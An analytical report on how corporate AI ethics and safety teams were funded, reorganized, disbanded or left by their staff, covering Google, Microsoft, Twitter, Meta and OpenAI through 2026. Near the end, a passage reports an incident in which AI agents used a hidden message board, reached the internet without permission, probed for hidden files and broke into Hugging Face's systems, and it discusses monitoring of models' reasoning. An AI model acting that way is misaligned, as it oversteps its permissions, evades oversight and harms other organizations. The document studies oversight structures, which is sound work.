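Most of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed had worked on official responsible-AI programs, but these programs gave them little authority. Engineers and product managers were generally friendly and said they wanted to help, but senior leaders did not give the teams enough support. A former engineer, called Morgan in the study, said that sometimes "no VP is willing to advocate for our team" when an ethical problem threatened a launch. Another interviewee, Ayesha, pointed out that leaders must have given some support or her team wouldn't have existed. But they had not paid for enough staff time, required reviews early in development, or let the team insist on changes before launch.

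Without those powers, the staff had to win people over one at a time. Dave, who worked in trust and safety, used to find the most influential person on a product team and make sure they were in the room when he presented his results. Kate avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and told teams she was there to help them make a better product. Ayesha needed engineers' time but couldn't ask for too much of it, because she would need their goodwill again. Ali and colleagues call such people "ethics entrepreneurs". Their results depended heavily on whom they were dealing with. Staff put more effort into receptive teams and sometimes gave up on indifferent ones, which may well have needed the most attention.

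Three features of these companies made persuasion harder. Product teams often asked for advice only when a launch was close and changes were expensive. Managers rewarded results they could count, such as revenue or monthly users, and ethics staff had few comparable numbers. One intern's job was to find evidence that a harmful feature would cost the company more than restricting it would, but he never saw any concrete enough. Frequent reorganizations could also break up the relationships that ethics staff depended on. The same intern's company reorganized so often that he had three bosses in three months.

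Staff also personally bore the risk of speaking up. Promotions depended on launches and growth, so anyone who delayed a launch could damage their own career as well as a colleague's. Dave left a company where he had started the AI ethics work. He expected to be the one to find a serious problem near a launch, and he saw no protection for himself if he reported it. Interviewees thought people from marginalized groups ran the greatest risk, partly because they cared most about the harms and felt obliged to object.

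In Aghion and Tirole's terms, these staff lacked formal authority, and many had little real authority either. Expertise gives staff influence only if managers consult them. One director at a large company told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult its fairness team and that fairness problems rarely came up, because the company was well managed. Academics had repeatedly criticized his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. Ali and colleagues also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of an ethics or responsible-AI team at their company.

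### Where reviewers could say no

Some organizations did give reviewers a formal say. Eight of the 17 people Hadley and colleagues interviewed worked with a board that reviewed algorithms, and five of those boards could approve or block an algorithm. All five were in health care or finance, and the only board in the technology sector had no decision-making power.

When the researchers asked what this kind of governance needs to succeed, ten interviewees named a good fit with the organization's existing controls and six named support from leaders. Three thought leadership support mattered most, and one said, roughly, that people care if their boss cares. Thirteen saw a conflict between responsible AI and profit, but two, from finance and health care, said their organizations would not compromise on review even when it was expensive.

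Seventeen interviews are too few to establish a pattern across whole industries. Still, a bank's model reviewers can often reject a model, whatever the chief executive thinks about algorithms, because the bank already has a strong risk function and regulators who expect one. This fits Ellul and Yerramilli's findings on powerful risk officers and suggests that power over releases depends at least as much on outside rules as on a leader's convictions. AI developers faced few comparable rules when these teams were forming.

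One interviewee told Hadley and colleagues that responsible-AI staff are often "among the first to be fired" because employers judge them by measures designed for programmers, such as code or efficiency. Those measures don't count the harms that staff prevent, which is a problem for safety teams too.

### How much one leader could do

Wang and colleagues report that senior people had "some, but not full, power" to raise the priority of responsible AI. One chief executive took up the subject after attending an academic conference on fairness in computing. A single enthusiastic leader was enough to raise its priority if that person was powerful, if the company was very hierarchical, or if it was small and its leaders agreed with one another. A leader's beliefs might matter more at frontier developers run by their founders, because those companies probably come closer to these conditions than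 Google or Microsoft does.

All 16 interviewees mentioned fear of bad publicity, and nearly all mentioned the law. But that fear didn't always help, since one company avoided talking about its responsible-AI work, or doing anything visible, because it feared that journalists would criticize whatever it did. Several interviewees also said that the work got more resources in good years, and some described hiring pauses and heavier workloads when the economy worsened. Wang and colleagues were looking for strategies that had worked, so their study probably makes persuasion look more effective than it usually is.

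One interviewee found that colleagues who "truly deeply care about AI safety" could be persuaded to care about fairness too, if the argument was about safety and long-term benefit. So a leader who fears catastrophe might be more receptive to an ethics team than the division between AI safety and AI ethics suggests.

### Signs of improvement since 2023

More recent research is somewhat more encouraging. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners, published between 2019 and August 2025. More than 120 of them mentioned that companies gave responsible AI a lower priority than other AI work. But studies from 2023 onward described more specialist jobs and more routine testing for bias, and some employers had made good documentation part of people's performance targets. In one of the reviewed studies, a researcher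 interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They thought AI ethics was being treated as more important by the second interview.

Deng and colleagues also found that teams remained badly understaffed, and that jobs in design, user research and policy were often insecure. Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research, so this is partly an insiders' account, though an unflattering one. The most famous closures of ethics teams happened even as the occupation as a whole was becoming more established.

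Frimpong (2026) is less hopeful, arguing in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* that competition can leave ethical oversight in place on paper while reducing its influence. Shorter schedules leave less time for review, and staff can no longer take concerns to someone who can act on them. This is close to decoupling, with competition as the cause. The evidence for that cause is thin because Frimpong relied on public documents from Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, which were all competing hard and had already had public controversies. A company under little competitive pressure would have made a useful comparison.

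### Google's Ethical AI team, 2020–21

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI research team. In late 2020 Google asked Gebru to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove its Google authors' names. She replied with conditions for staying. Gebru said that the company then fired her over a message to an internal email list for women and allies, in which she accused Google of supporting diversity only in words. Fortune (2020) reported that Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff that she had offered to resign and that the company had accepted.

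On February 18, 2021, Google put its responsible-AI groups under one executive, Marian Croak, who later signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn* (Grant and Bass, 2021) described this as a move to stabilize the groups after months of chaos. The next day Google fired Mitchell. The company told Fortune (2021) that she had broken its code of conduct and security policies by removing confidential documents and other employees' private data. At a staff meeting, Dean accepted "some amount of responsibility" for the loss of trust, The National reported. By April, Samy Bengio had resigned, according to Fortune (2021). He had managed Gebru and Mitchell, who considered him an ally, and the reorganization had reduced his responsibilities.

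Google continued its AI ethics research, and in May 2021 Croak said the company planned to double its research staff in the field to 200. But in about four months the original team had lost both of its leaders and a sympathetic manager, in a dispute that began with an unwelcome paper, so resources alone give too favorable a picture. Of the six parts of standing, the team lost the most on freedom to speak. The effect reached other employers too, because many of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed cited Gebru's departure as evidence of the risk they were running. This would be true even if Google's stated reasons for firing Mitchell were entirely accurate.

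### Microsoft's Ethics and Society team, 2022–23

Microsoft's ethics team helped product groups apply the company's AI principles to new designs. It had about 30 engineers, designers and philosophers in 2020. A reorganization in October 2022 left around seven, although 80 Level noted that Microsoft had moved most of the others to different jobs rather than laying them off. John Montgomery, a corporate vice president for AI, told the remaining staff that the team was "evolving". On March 6, 2023, they learned that Microsoft was closing the team.

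Platformer, the newsletter that broke the story, reported in *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* that the closure was part of a round of 10,000 layoffs. The journalist David Meyer reported in *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal* (2023) that Microsoft praised the team's "trailblazing work". Microsoft also said that its overall spending on responsible AI was rising, and it kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules. In May 2023, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote that nearly 350 employees worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full time.

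The push for speed explains this closure better than saving money does, since seven salaries are negligible for a company of Microsoft's size. Mackie (2023), in *AI Ethics Team Gutted at Microsoft*, retold Platformer's account of pressure from the chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly. Altman's fear of superhuman AI evidently did not protect the ethics staff at OpenAI's largest partner.

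Current and former employees told Platformer that the closure left nobody at Microsoft dedicated to connecting its AI principles with product design. But Microsoft kept staff who helped engineers apply its rules as well as staff who wrote them, so it had some grounds for saying that the work continued. The closure would be a clear case of decoupling if the remaining staff only wrote rules.

### Twitter's change of owner, 2022

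Twitter's ethics team had unusually strong support from executives. Rumman Chowdhury, who had worked with Rakova and colleagues on the interviews, ran the Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability team, which had fewer than 20 people. Twitter's leaders let it publish results that embarrassed the company, a freedom few ethics teams had. In May 2021 the team reported that Twitter's photo-cropping software favored white people over Black people and women over men, and Twitter cut back on automatic cropping. That October Twitter published research showing that its home timeline amplified right-leaning politicians more than left-leaning ones in six of the seven countries studied.

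Elon Musk completed his purchase of Twitter on October 27, 2022, and immediately fired its chief executive. On November 4 the company laid off about half of its employees and all but one member of Chowdhury's team. Musk said he had no choice because Twitter was losing more than $4 million a day. Those financial losses could explain cutting half the team, but not nearly all of it. Some transparency work continued in another form, and Twitter published much of its recommendation code the following March. Chowdhury later co-founded Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organizes public testing of AI models.

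This case undermines the claim that ethics teams were cut because leaders cared only about reputation, while safety teams are secure because leaders believe in catastrophic risk. Twitter's executives had made real sacrifices for their ethics team, which is better evidence of sincerity than any statement. They could no longer protect the team once they lost control of the company, and no rule required the new owner to keep it. A safety team with a sincere chief executive could also lose its protection through a sale, a boardroom dispute or a change of mind.

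Musk's warnings about AI didn't help the team either, because fearing human extinction gives a leader no reason to keep staff who measure political bias in a social network. A leader's fear of AI protects a team only if the team studies the harm the leader fears and the leader stays in charge. Twitter's takeover and mass layoffs were extreme, so the case shows that executive support can fail but not how often it does.

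### Meta's two teams, 2022–23

Meta broke up two teams about fourteen months apart. The first, Responsible Innovation, had roughly two dozen engineers, ethicists and others who looked for possible harms in the company's products. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2022 that Meta had disbanded it. Meta said it was still committed to the team's goals and that most of the staff would do similar work elsewhere at the company, though it didn't guarantee them new jobs.

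Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023. The Information reported that month that most members were moving to the group that built generative AI products and others to AI infrastructure. Meta said it would continue to invest in safe and responsible AI, and that the staff would keep supporting that work across the company.

Moving reviewers into a product group can help them. The people Ali and colleagues interviewed wanted to be involved earlier, and a specialist who sits with the designers hears about a bad idea months before a central reviewer would. But the specialist then works for the executive who wants to launch the product and who decides whether fairness testing or a new feature gets the next month of engineering time. The announcements don't show which effect was larger at Meta. A count of the launches the staff changed or delayed, before and after the move, would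 be much more informative.

Most people on the ethics teams that Microsoft and Meta disbanded appear to have moved to other jobs in the company first, so "cut" is a slightly misleading word. But they lost a separate team whose head could object to a launch without working for the person in charge of it.

### Teams that survived quietly

These cases became famous because the companies were famous and something dramatic happened. We can't tell how often ethics teams fail without knowing how many existed, and nobody has compiled a reliable list. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 large companies had an ethics team in 2021 and six had closed theirs by the end of 2023. Ninety percent of the teams would have survived, but almost all the news coverage would have been about the six that closed.

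Interview studies provide limited evidence about the teams that survived. Some of the boards Hadley and colleagues described were reviewing every model in their organizations, without publicity. Seven of the people Wang and colleagues interviewed said that news of other companies mistreating or dropping their responsible-AI teams had given companies a reason to set themselves apart. The well-known closures may therefore have helped some ethics teams elsewhere. But a team's survival is weak evidence that it has influence, since a decoupled team can last for years.

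Interview studies also have selection problems. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many refused because of nondisclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. The sample may be missing both the most frightened staff and contented staff who saw no reason to talk. All four studies include almost no executives. Ethics staff can describe what a leader did when a launch was at stake, but they can only guess what that leader believed. Some executives may have cared a great deal about bias, which makes these cases an imperfect baseline for comparing believers with cynics.

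Watching people work avoids some of these problems. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) draws on 11 meetings and four working sessions that researchers observed at a technology organization, and on interviews with five people there. But the organization was trying to spread responsible AI (RAI) practices to all its staff and had agreed to work with the researchers. A company that had just closed its ethics team would be much less likely to let researchers observe it.

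The timing also makes a comparison with safety teams harder. Microsoft, Meta and Twitter made most of these cuts in 2022 and 2023, while they were laying off thousands of people in all sorts of jobs. OpenAI and Anthropic were growing quickly in those years. A safety team there may have kept its staff through 2023 because the company's leaders feared catastrophic AI risk, or simply because the company was hiring. A harder test came when safety researchers and product groups competed for computing power.

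## How OpenAI's safety teams were funded, merged and dissolved

In July 2023, OpenAI promised a share of its computing power to research on controlling very advanced AI, which gave outsiders an unusually clear way to check whether its leaders' belief in catastrophic risk protected its safety teams. Over the next three years it closed the team at the center of that promise and two smaller teams, repeatedly changed the head of a fourth, and put its safety staff under a research executive. Because a team's work can continue after the team closes, or end while the team keeps its name, it helps to know where the people went after each change, who took over their tasks, whom the staff reported to, and what happened to the budget.

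### The promise of 20%

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). *Alignment* is the problem of getting an AI system to do what people intend, and the team's goal was to solve it for systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, co-led the team and gave themselves four years. They planned to build an AI system about as good as a human alignment researcher and then run it on a vast scale. In the announcement, they warned that superintelligence might arrive within the decade and could lead to human extinction.

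Leike said that most of OpenAI's previous alignment team had joined the new one, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023). The bigger change was in computing power, as OpenAI promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over four years.

OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, to be used over the four years to July 2027. The pledge was for work on superintelligence alignment in general rather than for the Superalignment team alone. OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute. People later remembered a larger promise. An article in Lawfare, for example, described a pledge to give the team 20 percent of the company's computing resources.

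Even the wording is ambiguous. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a person familiar with the team who said that nobody ever explained how to count the 20%. It could mean 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the total at the end (for example, 2% for three years and 14% in the fourth).

A fixed amount of computing power also becomes a smaller share of the total as a company grows. If OpenAI's computing power had tripled every year, a rate chosen only for illustration, a fifth of the July 2023 amount would have fallen to about 7% of the total after one year, 2% after two, and less than 1% after three. By 2026 OpenAI could probably have supplied it without product groups noticing. The promise therefore mattered most in its first year, when keeping it would have taken a substantial share of computing power from other work.

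### What the team received

OpenAI seems not to have made that sacrifice. About half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter and let researchers ask for more in between, but executives routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and other executives, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. The team still published some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said that the shortage of computing power held up its more ambitious ideas.

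OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. The sources were anonymous, but they agreed on the main point. Leike also wrote publicly after resigning that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

In May 2024, after both leaders had resigned, OpenAI told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was closing the ten-month-old team and reassigning them within the company. On a strict reading, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise, because it still had more than three years to deliver most of the total. But that defense holds only if OpenAI meant to leave most of the work until last on a problem it wanted to solve in four years.

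Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike's criticism by promising to "keep elevating our safety work". They put much more emphasis on testing the models OpenAI was developing, and less on theoretical approaches to future ones. OpenAI still had a head of alignment two years later, so alignment research continued in some form.

A leader who fears catastrophe could still close the team if they thought that testing current models does more to prevent catastrophe than theory about future ones. The writer in Lawfare therefore went too far in thinking the best explanation for the closure was that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously. Preferring testing might be a good reason to change what the team worked on, but it is a much weaker reason to keep refusing the team chips while it was still officially responsible for the problem.

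Office politics may explain more. Sutskever had voted to fire Altman in November 2023, and he never returned to work after Altman was back in charge. Kahn's sources said nobody else on the team had enough influence to win arguments over computing power, and five said access got worse after the board dispute. One source disagreed, saying access had been a problem from the beginning. The team had no way to enforce OpenAI's promise of computing power, and if that source is right, even having Sutskever, the chief scientist, as a leader did not get the team what it was promised.

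Reassigned staff kept their jobs, but the group did not stay together. In August, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that roughly 30 staff had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a person, and that only about 16 remained. He described people "individually giving up" rather than a purge.

### AGI Readiness, Preparedness and Mission Alignment

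Miles Brundage led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which worked on policies to help the company and society prepare for AGI. OpenAI closed the team when he resigned in October 2024. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) reported that the team's economists went to the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and that Brundage said the other staff were being "distributed among other teams". Meyer noted that OpenAI had already given some of Brundage's policy work to more senior recruits, which often happens to early employees of fast-growing companies.

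OpenAI offered Brundage money, computing credits and early access to models for his independent research. The offer suggests that OpenAI wasn't hostile to the subject, though an outside researcher can't delay a launch. Brundage also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier developer was ready for AGI, and that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. If he was right, their belief that the company was unprepared didn't stop them from closing the team that worked on preparing, though they may have expected other teams to do the job better.

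The Preparedness team had a steadier mandate, but three of its leaders each left the post within a year. OpenAI created the team in late 2023 to assess whether new models could cause catastrophic harm, and kept a separate Safety Systems team for its existing safety work. Aleksander Mądry, an MIT professor, set up Preparedness and ran it until July 2024, when OpenAI moved him to another research job, according to Palazzolo, in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the post about eight months later to become what he called an "intern" on a health care team. OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026, and he ran the team for about five months.

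OpenAI's formal review process outlasted its leaders. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the executives keep formal authority, and the safety staff have whatever real authority their expertise gives them. A new head of Preparedness takes over the procedure but has to earn that real authority again.

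At the time of the 2025 revision, a spokesperson said OpenAI had already spread its preparedness work across several teams. This matters for the later argument over whether the company disbanded Preparedness, because by then the team had not been a self-contained unit for more than a year.

Mission Alignment was a smaller team. Altman announced in September 2024 that Joshua Achiam would lead it, and OpenAI disbanded it about 16 months later. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the team had seven people, all of whom moved to other teams, while Achiam became "chief futurist". He announced in July 2026 that he was leaving.

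Accounts of the team's purpose differ. Platformer said its job was to promote OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit everyone. Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, cited the company's description of the team's work as keeping AI systems safe, trustworthy and in line with human values. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* called the team Superalignment's successor. But seven people promoting a mission could hardly replace a research group more than three times as large, so the label is misleading in that it suggests OpenAI closed the same team twice.

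### Safety moves under research

In July 2026 Johannes Heidecke, who had run Safety Systems since 2024, told staff he was leaving. Zeff broke the story in Wired, having seen a memo from Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, about a reorganization that preceded the departure. All safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at the company, would replace Heidecke in the interim and report to Glaese. Glaese reports to Chen, according to the blog post *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*.

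The reason Chen gave in his memo was that OpenAI was training models more often and releasing them sooner, which had made safety work harder to coordinate. He wanted safety staff to have an "earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. The same facts could support the opposite conclusion, since a faster schedule gives reviewers less time and makes it more awkward to object to a superior's plans.

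In July, OpenAI handed its safety teams to Glaese, who already ran alignment. The teams had not been fully independent before then. The Next Web counted the change as the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organization under a research leader.

The reorganization continued. In August, Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) cited a Wired report that the teams aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were in a "messy reorganization". In October, *OpenAI Safety Head David Robinson Resigns* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, relayed other media reports of Robinson's resignation during continued reshuffling. Despite the headline, he ran the safety transparency team, not OpenAI's whole safety organization.

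### Did OpenAI disband Preparedness?

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and made senior staff in existing teams responsible for subjects such as biological and cyber risk. A spokesperson replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI, all reporting to Jain.

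News outlets handled the denial differently. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) apologized for its original story and said the only change was that Scandinaro no longer led the team. The Next Web added the denial to the top of *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) but left the rest unchanged, noting that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report. It also argued that nobody disputed the division by subject. Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI to work on self-improving AI, and nobody appears to have lost a job.

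Much of this disagreement is about wording. In both accounts, the work continued, different people led different subjects, and Preparedness no longer had its own head. But The Next Web's original article said these leaders worked inside the teams building the product, whereas OpenAI's statement said they reported up to the head of safety. If OpenAI is right, the team lost less independence than the first reports suggested.

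Losing a dedicated head could still matter. The biology and cyber reviewers might each find a model manageable, but it could be dangerous if it can both help design a pathogen and break into a laboratory's computers. Someone has to consider both results together. OpenAI says this is Jain's job, but Jain also runs the rest of safety.

OpenAI continued to assess its models after the July change, so "reorganized" describes that change better than "disbanded" or Engadget's "single change to leadership". On September 1, in *Path to Astra*, the company rated a model as Critical for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework, the first time it had given any model that rating.

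### Where the people and the work went

| Change | People | Tasks | Reporting line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment closed, May 2024 | About 25 moved to other jobs in the company | Alignment research continued, with more emphasis on testing current models | The team lost its direct link to the chief scientist |
| Preparedness changed heads, 2024 and 2025 | Both outgoing heads took other jobs at OpenAI | Assessments continued, spread over several teams by April 2025 | The Safety Advisory Group took over governance |
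| AGI Readiness closed, October 2024 | Staff moved to several teams | Economic research continued; the fate of the rest is unclear | The economists moved under the chief economist |
| Mission Alignment closed, by February 2026 | Seven moved to other teams; Achiam became chief futurist | Unclear | The team's members went to separate teams |
| Safety merged into research, July 2026 | Heidecke left; Jain replaced him | Continued | Safety teams moved under Glaese |
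| Preparedness reorganized, July 2026 | Scandinaro took a narrower research role | Continued, divided by subject | Subject leads report to Jain, according to OpenAI |

Budgets are the largest gap in this evidence. Superalignment is the only case with even unofficial information about computing power, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether safety staff had more or less of it after the later mergers. Their resources could have risen or fallen regardless of whether the people in the table moved or their teams kept their names.

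Counting closures exaggerates how much safety work OpenAI lost. In August The Next Web called Preparedness the third safety structure that OpenAI had taken apart, after Superalignment and AGI Readiness. Its July article had listed Mission Alignment as the third. That makes four in total, but OpenAI continued at least part of the work of the two largest, Superalignment and Preparedness. The work most likely to have been lost is that of Mission Alignment and the non-economic part of AGI Readiness, because it is hard to find out who took it over.

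Microsoft and Meta similarly broke up their ethics teams but kept most of the staff. On this evidence, founders who feared catastrophe did not give safety teams a more stable place in the organization than ethics teams had.

Rapid growth and high turnover partly explain the short tenures. In 2026, OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Altman had told staff to drop "side quests". Twelve executives left that year, according to a Business Insider count that The Next Web cited in August. They included a chief revenue officer who announced her exit after eight months, about as long as Candela ran Preparedness. Short tenures therefore weren't limited to safety jobs, but they may do more damage there, because a reviewer who can't veto anything relies on colleagues' trust, and a new one has to earn it from scratch.

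### Integration or independence

The argument for integration is that safety researchers who work with the training team can object while a problem is still easy to fix. Researchers choose the training tasks and decide which behavior earns a reward, and those choices affect whether the finished model cheats or ignores its limits. A reviewer who first sees the model a few weeks before launch can ask for filters or a delay, but retraining it would be very expensive. Ethics staff described similar problems with late reviews to Ali and colleagues. The Next Web added that a central team can become a place where people file warnings without acting on them.

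Supporters of independent safety teams worry about who settles disagreements. Suppose a safety reviewer wants another month of tests, but the head of research wants to start the next training run. If the reviewer reports to the head of research, the head of research settles the dispute and may also decide the reviewer's next promotion. Critics of the July merger argued for this reason that safety staff would have less power to delay or block a product. Ellul and Yerramilli's study of banks partly supports them, since banks with stronger and more independent risk functions had fewer losses.

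Superalignment complicates the case for integrating safety teams with other research. The chief scientist led the team, and it requested chips through the same system as other research, yet a research executive turned down its requests. But a fully independent team would have needed chips from the same pool, and its leader might have had even less influence over the people allocating them. A computing budget that research executives couldn't reduce each quarter would have helped.

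The Hugging Face incident is a second test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who responded to an outage on July 5 didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. They fixed the immediate security problem and let the evaluations resume. Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems within about a week.

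The warning was missed more than a month before Chen's memo, so the merger can't have caused the failure. But the failure fits his complaint about coordination, since one group had information that another needed. OpenAI also later found that during a training run that contributed to the model behind the attack, agents had probed for hidden files and system settings increasingly often, and that training had reinforced this behavior. A release review would have come too late to stop the behavior, but someone monitoring the training run for safety might have caught it.

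Other details support independent oversight. OpenAI already had systems that monitored models' written reasoning in many training runs and in most internal use of coding agents, but it did not run them on these evaluations. It later calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. The evaluations were safety work, because OpenAI used them to decide what safeguards a model would need before release. Testing for dangerous abilities is itself a dangerous experiment, so the people who do it probably shouldn't be the only ones checking their precautions.

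After the incident, OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold and moved staff to security, safety and alignment. This is weak evidence that integrated safety teams were getting results, as supporters of the merger could claim, because the company's models had just attacked another business and almost any structure would have produced some caution after that. A better test would be a case in which a safety team asked for an expensive delay before anything had visibly gone wrong.

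The rules OpenAI began rewriting in August may matter more than who reports to whom. They cover when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, the company expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, this gives responders some formal authority, because they can pause without first persuading an executive. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and proposed requiring developers to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

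The argument for integration applies mostly to researchers who shape how a model behaves, and the argument for independence to people who judge whether it is safe enough. A company could put the researchers in its research division and have the reviewers report to the board. In July 2026 OpenAI put both groups under Glaese, which leaves the reviewers more dependent on what she and Chen believe about the risk. A chief executive who sincerely fears catastrophe could choose this arrangement in the hope of building safer models, so it is weak evidence about Altman's sincerity. But a change in who leads research, or in what they believe, would quickly affect the reviewers.

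OpenAI has since sought some independent assessment from outside the company. In November it described a pilot in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, with assessors from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire working inside OpenAI to examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The protocols cover how to resolve disputes, how assessors talk to employees, and when assessors can publish. Unlike Heidecke's former staff, these assessors work for other organizations, so an OpenAI reorganization can't move them under the head of research. But OpenAI can presumably decide not to extend the pilot.

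## Resignations and dismissals of safety staff

Much of what outsiders know about safety work at frontier developers comes from people who quit or lost their jobs. Counting these departures is easy, but it is hard to establish why they happened. A researcher might leave because executives ignored a warning or because a rival offered more money, and will usually prefer to give the first reason.

The economist Albert Hirschman wrote in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that someone who thinks an organization is getting worse can leave, which he called *exit*, or stay and try to change it, which he called *voice*. Loyal members put up with more and argue for longer before they leave.

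Resignations can weaken internal pressure for improvement, because the people who care most about quality, and would have argued hardest for it, often leave first. A safety team can therefore become more harmonious as its standing gets worse. But the option to resign also gives staff more influence, since managers have more reason to listen to someone who could easily leave, and safety researchers at these companies have plenty of other offers.

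Hirschman also noticed that people can't always escape the harm an organization does by leaving it. A researcher who quits OpenAI for fear of human extinction is still exposed to whatever OpenAI builds. If staying brings even a little influence, the researcher may feel more obliged to stay as the danger grows. Hirschman used this reasoning to explain why American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War so rarely resigned, though he suspected that staying also suited their careers. Safety staff can stay for years whether they are contented or horrified, so a low resignation rate is weak evidence that a company treats them well.

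### What different exits can show

People who resign in protest usually explain what went wrong, and they often know details that nobody else will publish. But outsiders hear only one side, from someone who has just given up a job and wants to believe the decision was right.

A dismissal is the company's decision, so it bears more directly on job security than a resignation does. But the facts about dismissals are harder to get, because employers rarely publish personnel files and both sides may be thinking about a lawsuit.

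A researcher who moves to a rival's safety team evidently still thinks safety work inside a frontier developer is worthwhile. The move suggests that the new employer offers something better, perhaps computing power, influence, old friends or pay. Jan Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks of leaving OpenAI in May 2024, and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, followed that August. Briefly's *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development* reported that Vallone, who had led OpenAI's research on model policy, also moved to Anthropic in early 2026. Others went in the opposite direction, including Dylan Scandinaro, who left Anthropic to run OpenAI's Preparedness team.

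Raw counts of departures don't show most of this or the size of the team. A newspaper could run the same headline about 14 safety researchers leaving within a year for each of the invented cases below.

| Team | Staff at start | Left | Joined | Share who left | Staff at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, not hiring | 30 | 14 | 0 | 47% | 16 |
| Small, hiring heavily | 30 | 14 | 20 | 47% | 36 |
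| Large, hiring steadily | 300 | 14 | 40 | 5% | 326 |

If 15% of technical staff at such companies leave in an ordinary year, 14 exits is about three times the normal number for a team of 30 and less than a third of the normal number for a team of 300. If the team of 30 also hired 20 people that year, it would end with 36, though it may have replaced experienced researchers with new ones who have less influence. Reporters seldom cover hiring, so people who follow the news would hear only about the departures.

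### OpenAI's departures in 2024

OpenAI lost safety staff throughout the first half of 2024. William Saunders left early in the year and Daniel Kokotajlo in April, according to Fortune (2024). Ilya Sutskever and Leike resigned within hours of each other in May, shortly before OpenAI closed the Superalignment team.

In an unusually specific explanation, Leike wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* also quotes his list of subjects he thought deserved much more of the company's attention, including security, monitoring, preparedness and effects on society. He was complaining about resources and priorities, and did not accuse anyone of lying about the risk. His complaint did not require that accusation, because a leader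 can believe in a danger and still give the next product most of the company's time.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman replied that they were not sure when OpenAI would reach its safety bar for future releases, and that "it's ok if that pushes out release timelines". Axios wrote that the resignations might show a deeper divide at OpenAI but were at least as likely to be the "last gasp" of dissent over its strategy of moving fast. However, safety staff kept leaving that summer, and two years later 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition for a slower pace.

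Sutskever had led the Superalignment team with Leike and left in the same week, but he criticized nobody and said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AGI. He then founded his own company, Safe Superintelligence. Any explanation of why people left the team depends on how much weight it gives to Leike's candid criticism relative to Sutskever's polite statement.

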